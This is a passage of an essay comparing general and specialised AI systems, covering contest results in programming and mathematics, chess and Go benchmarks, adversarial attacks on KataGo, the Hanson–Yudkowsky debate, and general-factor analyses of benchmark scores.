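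The paradox shows that pooling can reduce total error even when the tasks are unrelated, but it can also make the estimate of an unusually large quantity worse than if that quantity were estimated alone. So the result supports a general system when it is judged on all its tasks together, but doesn't guarantee a customer better performance on the one task they care about.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the statistical argument ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to use. Pooling data can make individuals easier to identify, and it gives malicious contributors more ways to corrupt the system. Fake accounts, for example, can influence what a recommendation service shows to billions of real users.

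Specialists can also benefit from positive transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues say that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, and they recommend learning it from large amounts of unlabelled data. A developer could therefore train a broad system first and then train it further on one task. The resulting specialist would owe part of its skill to the broad training, and only the later training would give it an advantage over the original system.

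### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make good use of computation eventually perform best, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first but later limited progress, and simpler methods overtook these programs as computation got cheaper. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should give programs methods for making discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

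Sutton's claim is about methods and is not an argument for general systems. The chess and Go programs among his examples each played a single game. Goldfeder and colleagues accept his lesson but distinguish domain knowledge, what the designers know about a subject, from domain focus, training a system for that subject alone. As computation grows, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but they expect the system to keep benefiting from a focus on proteins. The change from AlphaGo to AlphaZero fits this distinction, since DeepMind stopped using human games but still trained the program for particular board games.

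The distinction is sound, but it leaves specialists with a smaller advantage than they once had. A team of Go experts used to have knowledge that money could not easily replace. If that knowledge stops mattering, the specialist's remaining advantage is that more of its data, computation and capacity go to one task, and a developer with a larger budget can match that.

### Specialised workers and specialised machines

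El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that it is better to specialise machines than people. They describe good reasons to object to extreme specialisation in human work. The sociologist Georges Friedmann criticised assembly lines and wrote of "work in crumbs", and research has linked narrow jobs to boredom, disengagement and a loss of purpose. They argue that these objections don't apply to machines, because an algorithm doesn't get bored and people have no moral duty to protect it.

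Some of the economic reasons for specialising people don't apply to computers either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Adam Smith's pin factory, which divided pin-making into 18 operations. Productivity rose partly because the workers had simpler tasks and less idle time between them. A computer can switch tasks almost instantly, and 18 copies of one broad system could each take one operation. Work can therefore be divided among general systems.

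Their other arguments are mainly about safety. They count a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. Such a system usually needs varied training data, often collected from across the web, and private or malicious material is harder to find in a varied collection. A specialised component is easier to examine. For example, cryptographers have studied SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, for decades because it does one well-defined thing. Engineers can also limit the damage from a fault or an attack by giving a component only the access its task requires. A photo classifier, for instance, doesn't need an internet connection.

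El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that larger models are more vulnerable, because extra parameters give attackers more room to bias the training unnoticed. This counts against size more than against generality, since they note that a system with a single function, such as recommending content, can have trillions of parameters. These safety arguments show that buyers may have reason to prefer a specialist even when it performs no better, but not that a general system performs its tasks less well.

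The safety benefits depend on specifying exactly what a system should do and what it can't do safely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that this is very hard for tasks such as drafting emails, translating and recommending content. Some tasks would need an enormously long specification, and people disagree about what others, such as content moderation, should achieve. For these, they propose specifying who decides and by what procedure, as constitutions do for laws. They also warn that a tool too closely adapted to one setting can fail in another.

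The prediction in the Scientific American post also doesn't cover tasks that are hard to specify. Translating a lawyer's letter, for example, can require knowledge of contracts, local customs and the dispute behind the letter. A system that did this well would need so much general knowledge that the label "translation specialist" would give little idea of its breadth.

### When each prediction should hold

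A specialist should outperform a generalist when the task has a precise goal, plentiful data and little in common with other tasks, and when the generalist has to divide a fixed budget among them all. Go fits this description unusually well. Its rules define success, a program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, and training on an unrelated task such as cooking is unlikely to improve the program's play.

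A general system should outperform a specialist when data for the task are scarce and related tasks can supply what is missing, or when the task keeps changing in ways nobody can specify in advance. It should nearly match a specialist when it has enough capacity to keep tasks from interfering with one another and a budget large enough to give each task as much as a specialist would.

Many valuable tasks have some features that favour a specialist and others that favour a general system. Programming has plentiful data and many results that a computer can check, which favours a specialist. But a programmer also has to understand what a customer wants, and a system may learn that from ordinary writing. Theory can't settle such cases without measurements of how much training on other tasks helps or interferes, and what the extra capacity costs.

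## How general systems have fared against specialised ones

General and specialised AI systems have attempted similar problems in programming and mathematics contests under published rules, so their results provide some empirical evidence of how the two compare. In both kinds of contest, a general system overtook a specialised one within about a year, but specialised programs still lead in chess and Go.

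### Contest programming: o1-ioi against o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, which it had adapted from its general model o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's own report, describes how the team made o1-ioi a specialist by giving o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and designing by hand a strategy for choosing which programs to submit.

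The strategy split each problem into the subtasks that the organisers score separately. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 programs and 256 random test inputs. The system then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every test input. It scored each group using a learned scoring function and the number of tests its programs failed. It then submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask. The team had tuned this scoring by replaying earlier Olympiads.

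o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156, so the strategy was worth 57 points. If the organisers had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system couldn't reliably pick them out.

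OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same six problems with the limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. This time the team didn't split up the problems. They had o3 write 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its answers with the fast one's. People had built similar checking into o1-ioi by hand.

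The scores don't isolate the effect of the hand-designed strategy, because o3 had also had far more training than o1. A fair test would have applied the strategy to o3 as well. OpenAI's simulations of contests on CodeForces, a site that rates programmers by their results, help to separate the effects of strategy and training.

| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
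| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 to produce o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points. Three-quarters of that gain came from the strategy and the rest from the extra training. o3, the next general model, scored another 510 points higher. The gain from specialisation was large, but only about the same size as o3's gain over o1-ioi.

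o1-ioi was also a much milder specialist than AlphaGo. It was a language model with extra preparation for one kind of contest, and it could presumably still have written an email. The experiment therefore tests whether such preparation pays, and says little about what a program that could do nothing else might have achieved.

In 2025, OpenAI entered the programming Olympiad with a group of general-purpose models, none of them custom-built for the contest. The Decoder (2025) reported that only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of them. The best of these models had also reached gold standard at that year's mathematics Olympiad, and OpenAI did not modify it for programming. About a month later, Breuer (2025) announced in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved a problem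 that no university team solved.

Specialised methods remain useful to developers with weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Like the o1-ioi team, they generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes more extensive specialisation, with selected problems, two stages of extra training and repeated correction of answers. The developers used the 2025 Olympiad to choose their methods, so the 2026 Olympiad is the better test of those methods.

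### Mathematics: AlphaProof against Gemini

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school-age contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, DeepMind tried that year's problems with two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for everything else.

AlphaProof works much like AlphaGo, and some of the same people built it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that replaces the Go board with Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A neural network takes in what remains to be proved, suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be, and a tree search explores the suggestions. The system loses one point for each step, so it learns to look for short proofs.

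A Go program can generate endless practice from one starting position, but a mathematics program needs many different problems, and people had written few of them in Lean. AlphaProof's team therefore used a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to turn about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. The main training took as much computing as a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips, would do in about 80,000 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test, on variants of each problem.

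Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two systems together solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, whereas student contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours each.

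A year later, DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the general model explores several lines of reasoning at once. It solved five problems and scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

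The seven-point gain exaggerates the improvement because the problems change each year. The threshold for gold was 29 in 2024 and, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), 35 in 2025, so the specialised systems missed gold by one point and the general model reached it exactly. The reduction in time and human help is much more impressive. However, Luong and Lockhart report how many hours Deep Think took but not how many chips it used, and enough chips can do several days' computing in an afternoon.

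Google had also prepared Deep Think for the contest. It trained the system further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. Gemini is still a general system, but this preparation gave it some of a specialist's advantages. AlphaProof kept one advantage because a computer had verified its proofs, while human graders had to read Deep Think's.

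By 2026 the Olympiad had become too easy to separate the best systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. An investor, Deedy Das, then gave the problems to four more models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. Three were from developers of general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI), and the fourth was from Axiom Math, a start-up devoted to mathematics. The Olympiad's organisers graded the two Chinese entries, but Jurnalul reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the other four. Even if all the marks are right, a tie can't show whether Axiom's model is better than the others.

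FrontierMath is a set of maths problems meant to be extremely difficult even for human experts. Reasoning models of early 2025 could solve about a quarter of them, according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on AI progress. But that score isn't a comparison between a general system and a specialised one.

### Chess and Go, where specialists still lead

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested language models against a chess program of adjustable strength. Only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated about 611, while Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839 there.

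General models improved a lot at chess within a year. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several models each play 32 games against eight chess engines, and estimated the models' ratings on the scale used by the chess site Lichess.

| Player | Kind | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | language model joined to a chess network | 2697 |
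| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general | 1822 |
| C1-4B | small language model trained for chess | 514 (lost every game) |
| Median grandmaster | human | 2730 |

Ratings from the two sites aren't interchangeable, but the best general models have clearly gone from beginners to strong amateurs. They also did far better than C1-4B, one of the specialised chess models, though they are much larger.

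QUEEN did better because it contains a chess program. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at nearly superhuman strength without search, so that the language model could read Leela's internal representation of the board. They taught the language model to answer questions about positions, then improved it over seven rounds. In each round, it analysed the positions that its best candidate moves led to and learned from the combined analysis. When they left Leela out of an early version, the rating fell from 1782 to 514. QUEEN also costs less to run than the general models it beat, because it has roughly a thousandth as many parameters.

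QUEEN's advantage on any single move is fairly small. In 1,000 positions from human games, its first choice avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, against 89.0% for Gemini. But if mistakes were independent, QUEEN would play 40 moves without a serious mistake in about 31% of games, and Gemini in about 1%. A general system can therefore perform almost as well as a specialist when tested on single answers and still lose nearly every game.

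The basic design of language models can support strong chess play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model with the same architecture as Llama, a family of general language models, that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. General language models probably play poorly because little of their training concerns chess. But even 2630 is well below the best specialised programs, such as Stockfish, which is free, runs on a laptop and would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player.

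*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in Go. It tested models on 1,000 positions in which KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, had marked good moves, and counted how often each model chose one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 17.6%, compared with 67.4% for a specialised network that imitates human beginners. Both general models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better, as they do at chess.

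Ma and colleagues also trained a language model to play Go without giving up its other abilities. They combined mathematics and programming problems with 10 million Go positions that KataGo had analysed, then used reinforcement learning to reward moves that KataGo ranked highly. The smaller version of their model, LoGos, chose a good move 88.1% of the time, up from 1.4% for the model they started with. They report that LoGos plays about as well as human professionals.

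Learning Go seems to have done little harm to LoGos's other abilities. LoGos scored 93.2% on a standard mathematics test, where the ordinary version of the same model scored 92.6%, and 37.9% on a test of graduate-level science, where the ordinary version scored 39.9%. LoGos also had extra mathematics training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of Go. It still plays Go well below the level of KataGo, which supplied the analysis LoGos learned from and plays far better than any professional.

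### Whether calling an engine counts

A general model that runs the chess engine Stockfish can supply Stockfish's moves, which is enough for someone who only wants good moves. But the results would measure Stockfish's play, so they don't help show whether breadth reduces performance.

Some uses of tools avoid this problem. OpenAI's models ran their own programs during the programming tests, but the software that runs a program cannot solve contest problems itself, so the skill was the model's. AlphaProof's use of Lean was similar, because Lean checks proofs but does not find them.

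A system can also play worse than an engine it contains. QUEEN is rated lower than Leela, the network inside it. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 538 times. These differences may do no harm when several moves are about equally good, but QUEEN's lower rating means that it sometimes departs from Leela's choice when it shouldn't. A general model that called Stockfish and then played a different move could have the same problem.

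Building a good game engine is harder than using an existing one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to develop game-playing programs. On a small 13×13 Go board, these programs scored no more than 2.2% against KataGo running with almost no search. Their best result against any version of KataGo was 15%, with an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points. The researchers wanted methods that work for many games, so this wasn't an all-out attempt at Go. Still, according to the tool-making argument, a general system could build AlphaGo if it needed to, and here programs developed with language models lost almost every game to a specialist that people had built.

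### How KataGo loses to weak opponents

Even a superhuman Go program plays some positions worse than an amateur. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat one such program, KataGo. An adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could use that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

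The main adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudges, so that KataGo loses a large group it could have saved. Human experts have learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

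Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first added examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training. The old adversary then won no games, but after further training with 8% as much computation as the defence had used, it won 92%. The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. A new adversary beat the resulting program in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much training computation. More search gave some protection, but an adversary from the same nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program examined about 65,000 positions per move. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and adversaries beat that too.

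The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may get little practice in positions it never creates, however many games it plays. Amateurs, by contrast, can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation.

So "superhuman" describes a program's results in the positions that normally arise, not in every position. If each Go position counted as a separate task, KataGo would not be clearly ahead of a competent amateur, because the amateur would play some of them better. This qualification is narrow, since KataGo still beats practically anyone who doesn't know the method. The findings also give no reason to think a general system would be safer, since Tseng and colleagues point out that attackers can make language models fail badly too.

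### Why the results differ between tasks

Protein structure prediction is the most important case outside games and contests. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and nobody can produce more of them as easily as a Go program produces games. Its best-known rivals are also programs built for proteins, so the case for specialised systems here rests more on the expectation that they will do better than on scores against general ones. Hassabis and Goldfeder and colleagues share that expectation, although they disagree about general intelligence.

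| Task | How developers check an answer | Material for practice | Overlap with other tasks | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | run it on tests | past problems and published code | large | general systems |
| Olympiad mathematics | Lean or human graders | about a million written problems | large | general systems, then a tie at full marks |
| Chess and Go | play the game out | unlimited self-play | small | specialists |
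| Protein structure | laboratory measurement | known structures and sequences | small | specialists, by expectation |

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that the easier a task is to measure, the easier it is to automate. That may explain why AI does well at all of these tasks, but it can't explain why general systems lead in some and specialised systems in others, because all the tasks have a clear measure of success. Quick practice doesn't explain the difference either, since general systems lead in programming and specialised systems lead in Go, even though programs are quick to test and Go games are quick to play.

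Of the possible explanations, overlap with other tasks fits the results best. Mathematics and programming appear throughout the text that general models learn from, and reasoning that helps with one often helps with the other. OpenAI, for example, used a single model for both Olympiads. By contrast, Ma and colleagues note that models have little written reasoning about Go to learn from. This pattern agrees with the theoretical prediction that specialists do best at tasks that have little in common with others, though a handful of tasks is a weak test of it.

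Commercial demand explains the same pattern about as well. Many customers will pay for a model that programs but hardly any for one that plays Go, so developers have put far more effort into programming. LoGos improved rapidly after training on Go, which supports this explanation. If this is right, the lead of specialised systems in board games partly reflects what companies have chosen to work on, and a determined developer could narrow it.

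None of these comparisons held the training budget fixed. A large general model may have had more training on mathematics than AlphaProof did. If so, its success would show that a system with a large enough budget can be both broad and good at mathematics, but not whether breadth lowers performance at a given budget. The comparison between o1 and o1-ioi comes closest to a controlled one, since both started from the same model, and there the specialist was clearly better. To measure how much breadth reduces performance on a task, a developer would have to train two systems of the same size with the same total budget, one on that task alone and the other on many, and then compare them on that task. If the broad system got extra budget for its other tasks, the comparison would instead test whether it can match the specialist when given more training overall.

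## Whether broad ability comes from one mechanism, and in a human pattern

General systems seem to do best at tasks that overlap with many others, so some of what they learn must be useful for many tasks. If one mechanism produced nearly all of a machine's abilities, those abilities might improve together and pass through a human-like stage. This is much less likely if each ability needs its own knowledge and components. Two writers on AI argued about this in 2017, after DeepMind announced a successor to AlphaGo.

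### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and never saw a human game. One network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For each position, it gave every move a probability p and estimated who would win, v. These guided a tree search. Because the search looked ahead, the share of its simulations that went through each move, π, was usually a better guide to good play than p. Training adjusted the network to reduce

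(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over moves a,

where z is the result of the game. (The full formula adds a small penalty on large parameters.) The first part is small when the network predicts the winner, and the second is smallest when its first impression of a position matches what the search concluded. A better network then makes the next search better, and that search gives the network a better target.

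In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero as evidence in his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI becomes enormously more capable in a very short time. Hanson doubted this would happen because he expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on special-purpose components that many companies would build and sell to one another, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky expected a better basic design to matter more, as he thought it had in the change from chimpanzees to humans.

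AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. It had a simpler design than its predecessors and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's view gave no reason to expect these results. He granted that the program was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. But he thought people could learn something about the power of simple methods before general AI existed.

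Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more tool among many. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting statistical models, using simple methods that work in many fields, but this hadn't brought them near human breadth. Most software solves real problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, so finding one more doesn't show how many are needed.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson called AlphaGo a "lump", meaning an unusually large step, but said it was in keeping with 70 years of occasional large steps in computing. He recalled that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they underestimated the range of other tasks. He expected AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several.

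Hanson had the stronger argument about AlphaGo Zero itself. The program showed that human knowledge of a domain can be unnecessary when a computer has the rules and can practise almost without limit. Very few domains meet both conditions, and a single success in one of them is weak evidence of how many methods a broad system would need.

### What AlphaZero and language models added

AlphaZero strengthened Yudkowsky's case a little. DeepMind applied nearly the same training method to Go, chess and shogi, and produced a superhuman player of each. But it trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. All three games also have two players, fixed rules and no hidden information, so they are a small sample of the tasks Hanson had in mind.

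Language models are better evidence because they are broad. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, training a network to predict the next word of ordinary web text gave better results on many language tasks than the specialised models that had dominated them. Developers hadn't built separate components for translation and summarising. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected, and it happened within a few years of an interview in which Hanson talked about timescales of centuries.

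Hanson was right about other things. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human knowledge, although AlphaGo Zero learned without it. The most successful way to build a machine with broad abilities has been to train it on the written record of human skills, even though Yudkowsky had written that "our accumulated skills are crap". Developers now also pay for specialised practice material for particular industries, which Epoch AI treats as evidence that general training doesn't supply everything.

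No laboratory has left the others behind, either. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the ten strongest models of late 2025, which came from several companies, were within 0.2 units of each other on the paper's scale. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the gap is about four months of progress.

A simple training method can produce broad ability if the training data is vast and varied. But the resulting system might have learned one ability that it uses for every task, or thousands of separate ones. Researchers have tried to find out which by looking for patterns in test scores, a technique borrowed from psychology.

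### What a general factor in human scores shows

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later studies have found the same in many populations. This tendency is measured by a correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise together in perfect step and 0 when there is no straight-line relationship between them. When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, a statistician can calculate a single score for each person that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. In humans this score, called the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

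That paper separates *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause. Hardly anyone disputes the summary. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed the brain's speed or a particular network within it. But several theories predict the same correlations without a single cause. In one, abilities help each other grow, so a child who reads well learns more mathematics. In another, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests happen to share some of them.

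Thomson's idea is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose a mind has 100 small abilities that are completely independent of each other, and each test adds up 50 of them chosen at random. Two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. If *n* tests all have a correlation of *r* with each other, the general factor accounts for

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

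of the variation. For ten tests this comes to 55%, about what psychologists find in people, although by construction this mind contains no general ability at all.

Defenders of a single cause point out that general factors from different sets of tests agree almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.95. Thomson's model can produce such correlations too. In the example, total scores on two separate sets of 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95, because each set samples nearly everything in the mind. The general factor also predicts education, health and performance at work, but a sum of many small abilities could predict these just as well.

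### General factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers apply this method to AI by treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. The tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI systems.

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in a much larger group of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a few such summary scores to predict models' performance on other tasks. The *ADELE* blog attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence, and machines may need a different set.

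More recent studies mostly find one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed scores on tasks such as spotting sarcasm and recognising a shape from the code that draws it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely reported benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) added tests meant to resemble paid work, such as serving a bank's customers.

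| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Some of these percentages are shares of the total variation in scores, and others are shares of only the variation the tests have in common, so small differences between rows mean little. Most are still higher than the 40–60% typical of people.

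Zhu also tested how much information a single score leaves out. He hid the scores on one work-like benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained about 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained about 81%. The three factors' advantage was statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with another family of methods.

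Finding a large factor is also fairly easy. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found a "creativity" factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of scores on a set of letter puzzles, and they took this as a sign that it is distinct from reasoning ability. But one set of puzzles measures only a small part of a model's other abilities, and a collection of tests on almost any subject might produce a large factor.

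### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this pattern is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one overall score. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. They assume that model *m* scores on benchmark *b*

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, GPT-4 would score about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%.

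The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. They say that no single number can really capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

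The exceptions show some specialisation. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI found the same pattern in another way. The largest component in its data accounted for about half the variation. Models scored high on a second, borderline component if they were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The author named this component "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised Claude in its benchmark weights.

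Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index even if it is very capable in its own domain. AlphaGo would be an extreme case, since it couldn't attempt any of the questions. The factor studies leave out such systems too. They find that abilities correlate among models that developers intended to be good at many things, but don't establish that this holds for any AI someone might build.

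### Scale and shared training

The general factor in AI could be explained by money if larger budgets buy improvement in many unrelated skills at once. Similarly, rich countries tend to have both better hospitals and better railways because they can pay for both, even though the two require different skills.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. In his own data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the improvement that size alone would predict, so size explains a good part of the correlation but not nearly all of it.

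Release date has a similar effect, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that including models from many years can inflate such figures. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the time trend from its scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the same kind of adjustment lowered the share from 74.5% to 59.6%. With 96 models, the uncertainty range for that change ran from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a drop of 33, so he couldn't be sure that release date affected the share at all.

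These adjustments may remove too much or too little. Newer models are better partly because of real advances in general ability, and adjusting for release date removes those advances too. But companies can still spend different amounts on data and testing for models of the same size and date, and a company that spends heavily on one subject probably spends heavily on others.

There is also less evidence than the number of models suggests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the public leaderboard that Kearns used, and noted that many entries are variants of a few originals. They compared six possible structures and favoured one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that gains from size on one benchmark can come with losses on another, so even where a general factor is strong, extra size doesn't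 improve everything equally.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports signs that specialisation is growing beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, the paper found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and that the ten averaged −0.24. Removing the component accounts for most of this negative average. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and five such scores must have an average correlation of about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Hard mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with short programming tasks.

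The paper also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The earlier group had eight models and the later one four, so this is weak evidence at most.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. If developers stopped working on one ability, it would keep improving only in the deep world.

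The best test would therefore be a task that nobody had trained models to do. Go was nearly such a task for the general models of early 2025, which played it badly, while LoGos, a language model with extra training on Go, reached roughly professional strength. Claudiness also suggests that ability depends on specific training, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics without similar effort. However, early language models gained many abilities that nobody had trained separately. The evidence fits a mixture of the two worlds, in which a shared ability helps with many tasks but leaves large gaps where developers haven't trained for them.

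The prior probability that an AI will be human-like depends heavily on how many independent factors control its abilities. A handful of factors is more plausible than one or thousands. But the factors found so far describe how models differ from one another. They don't show that a model's strengths resemble a person's.

### Why a common factor doesn't make a profile human-like

Suppose three models take tests of law and of unfamiliar video games, and the average adult scores 50 on each. The first model scores 60 in law and 5 in games, the second 75 and 10, and the third 90 and 15. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation between the models. But all three are better than the average adult at law and much worse at games. A factor analysis would not show this, because it compares the models only with each other. Testing whether a model's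 profile is human-like requires comparing it with people on each ability.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from a standard theory of human abilities. The theory places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed.

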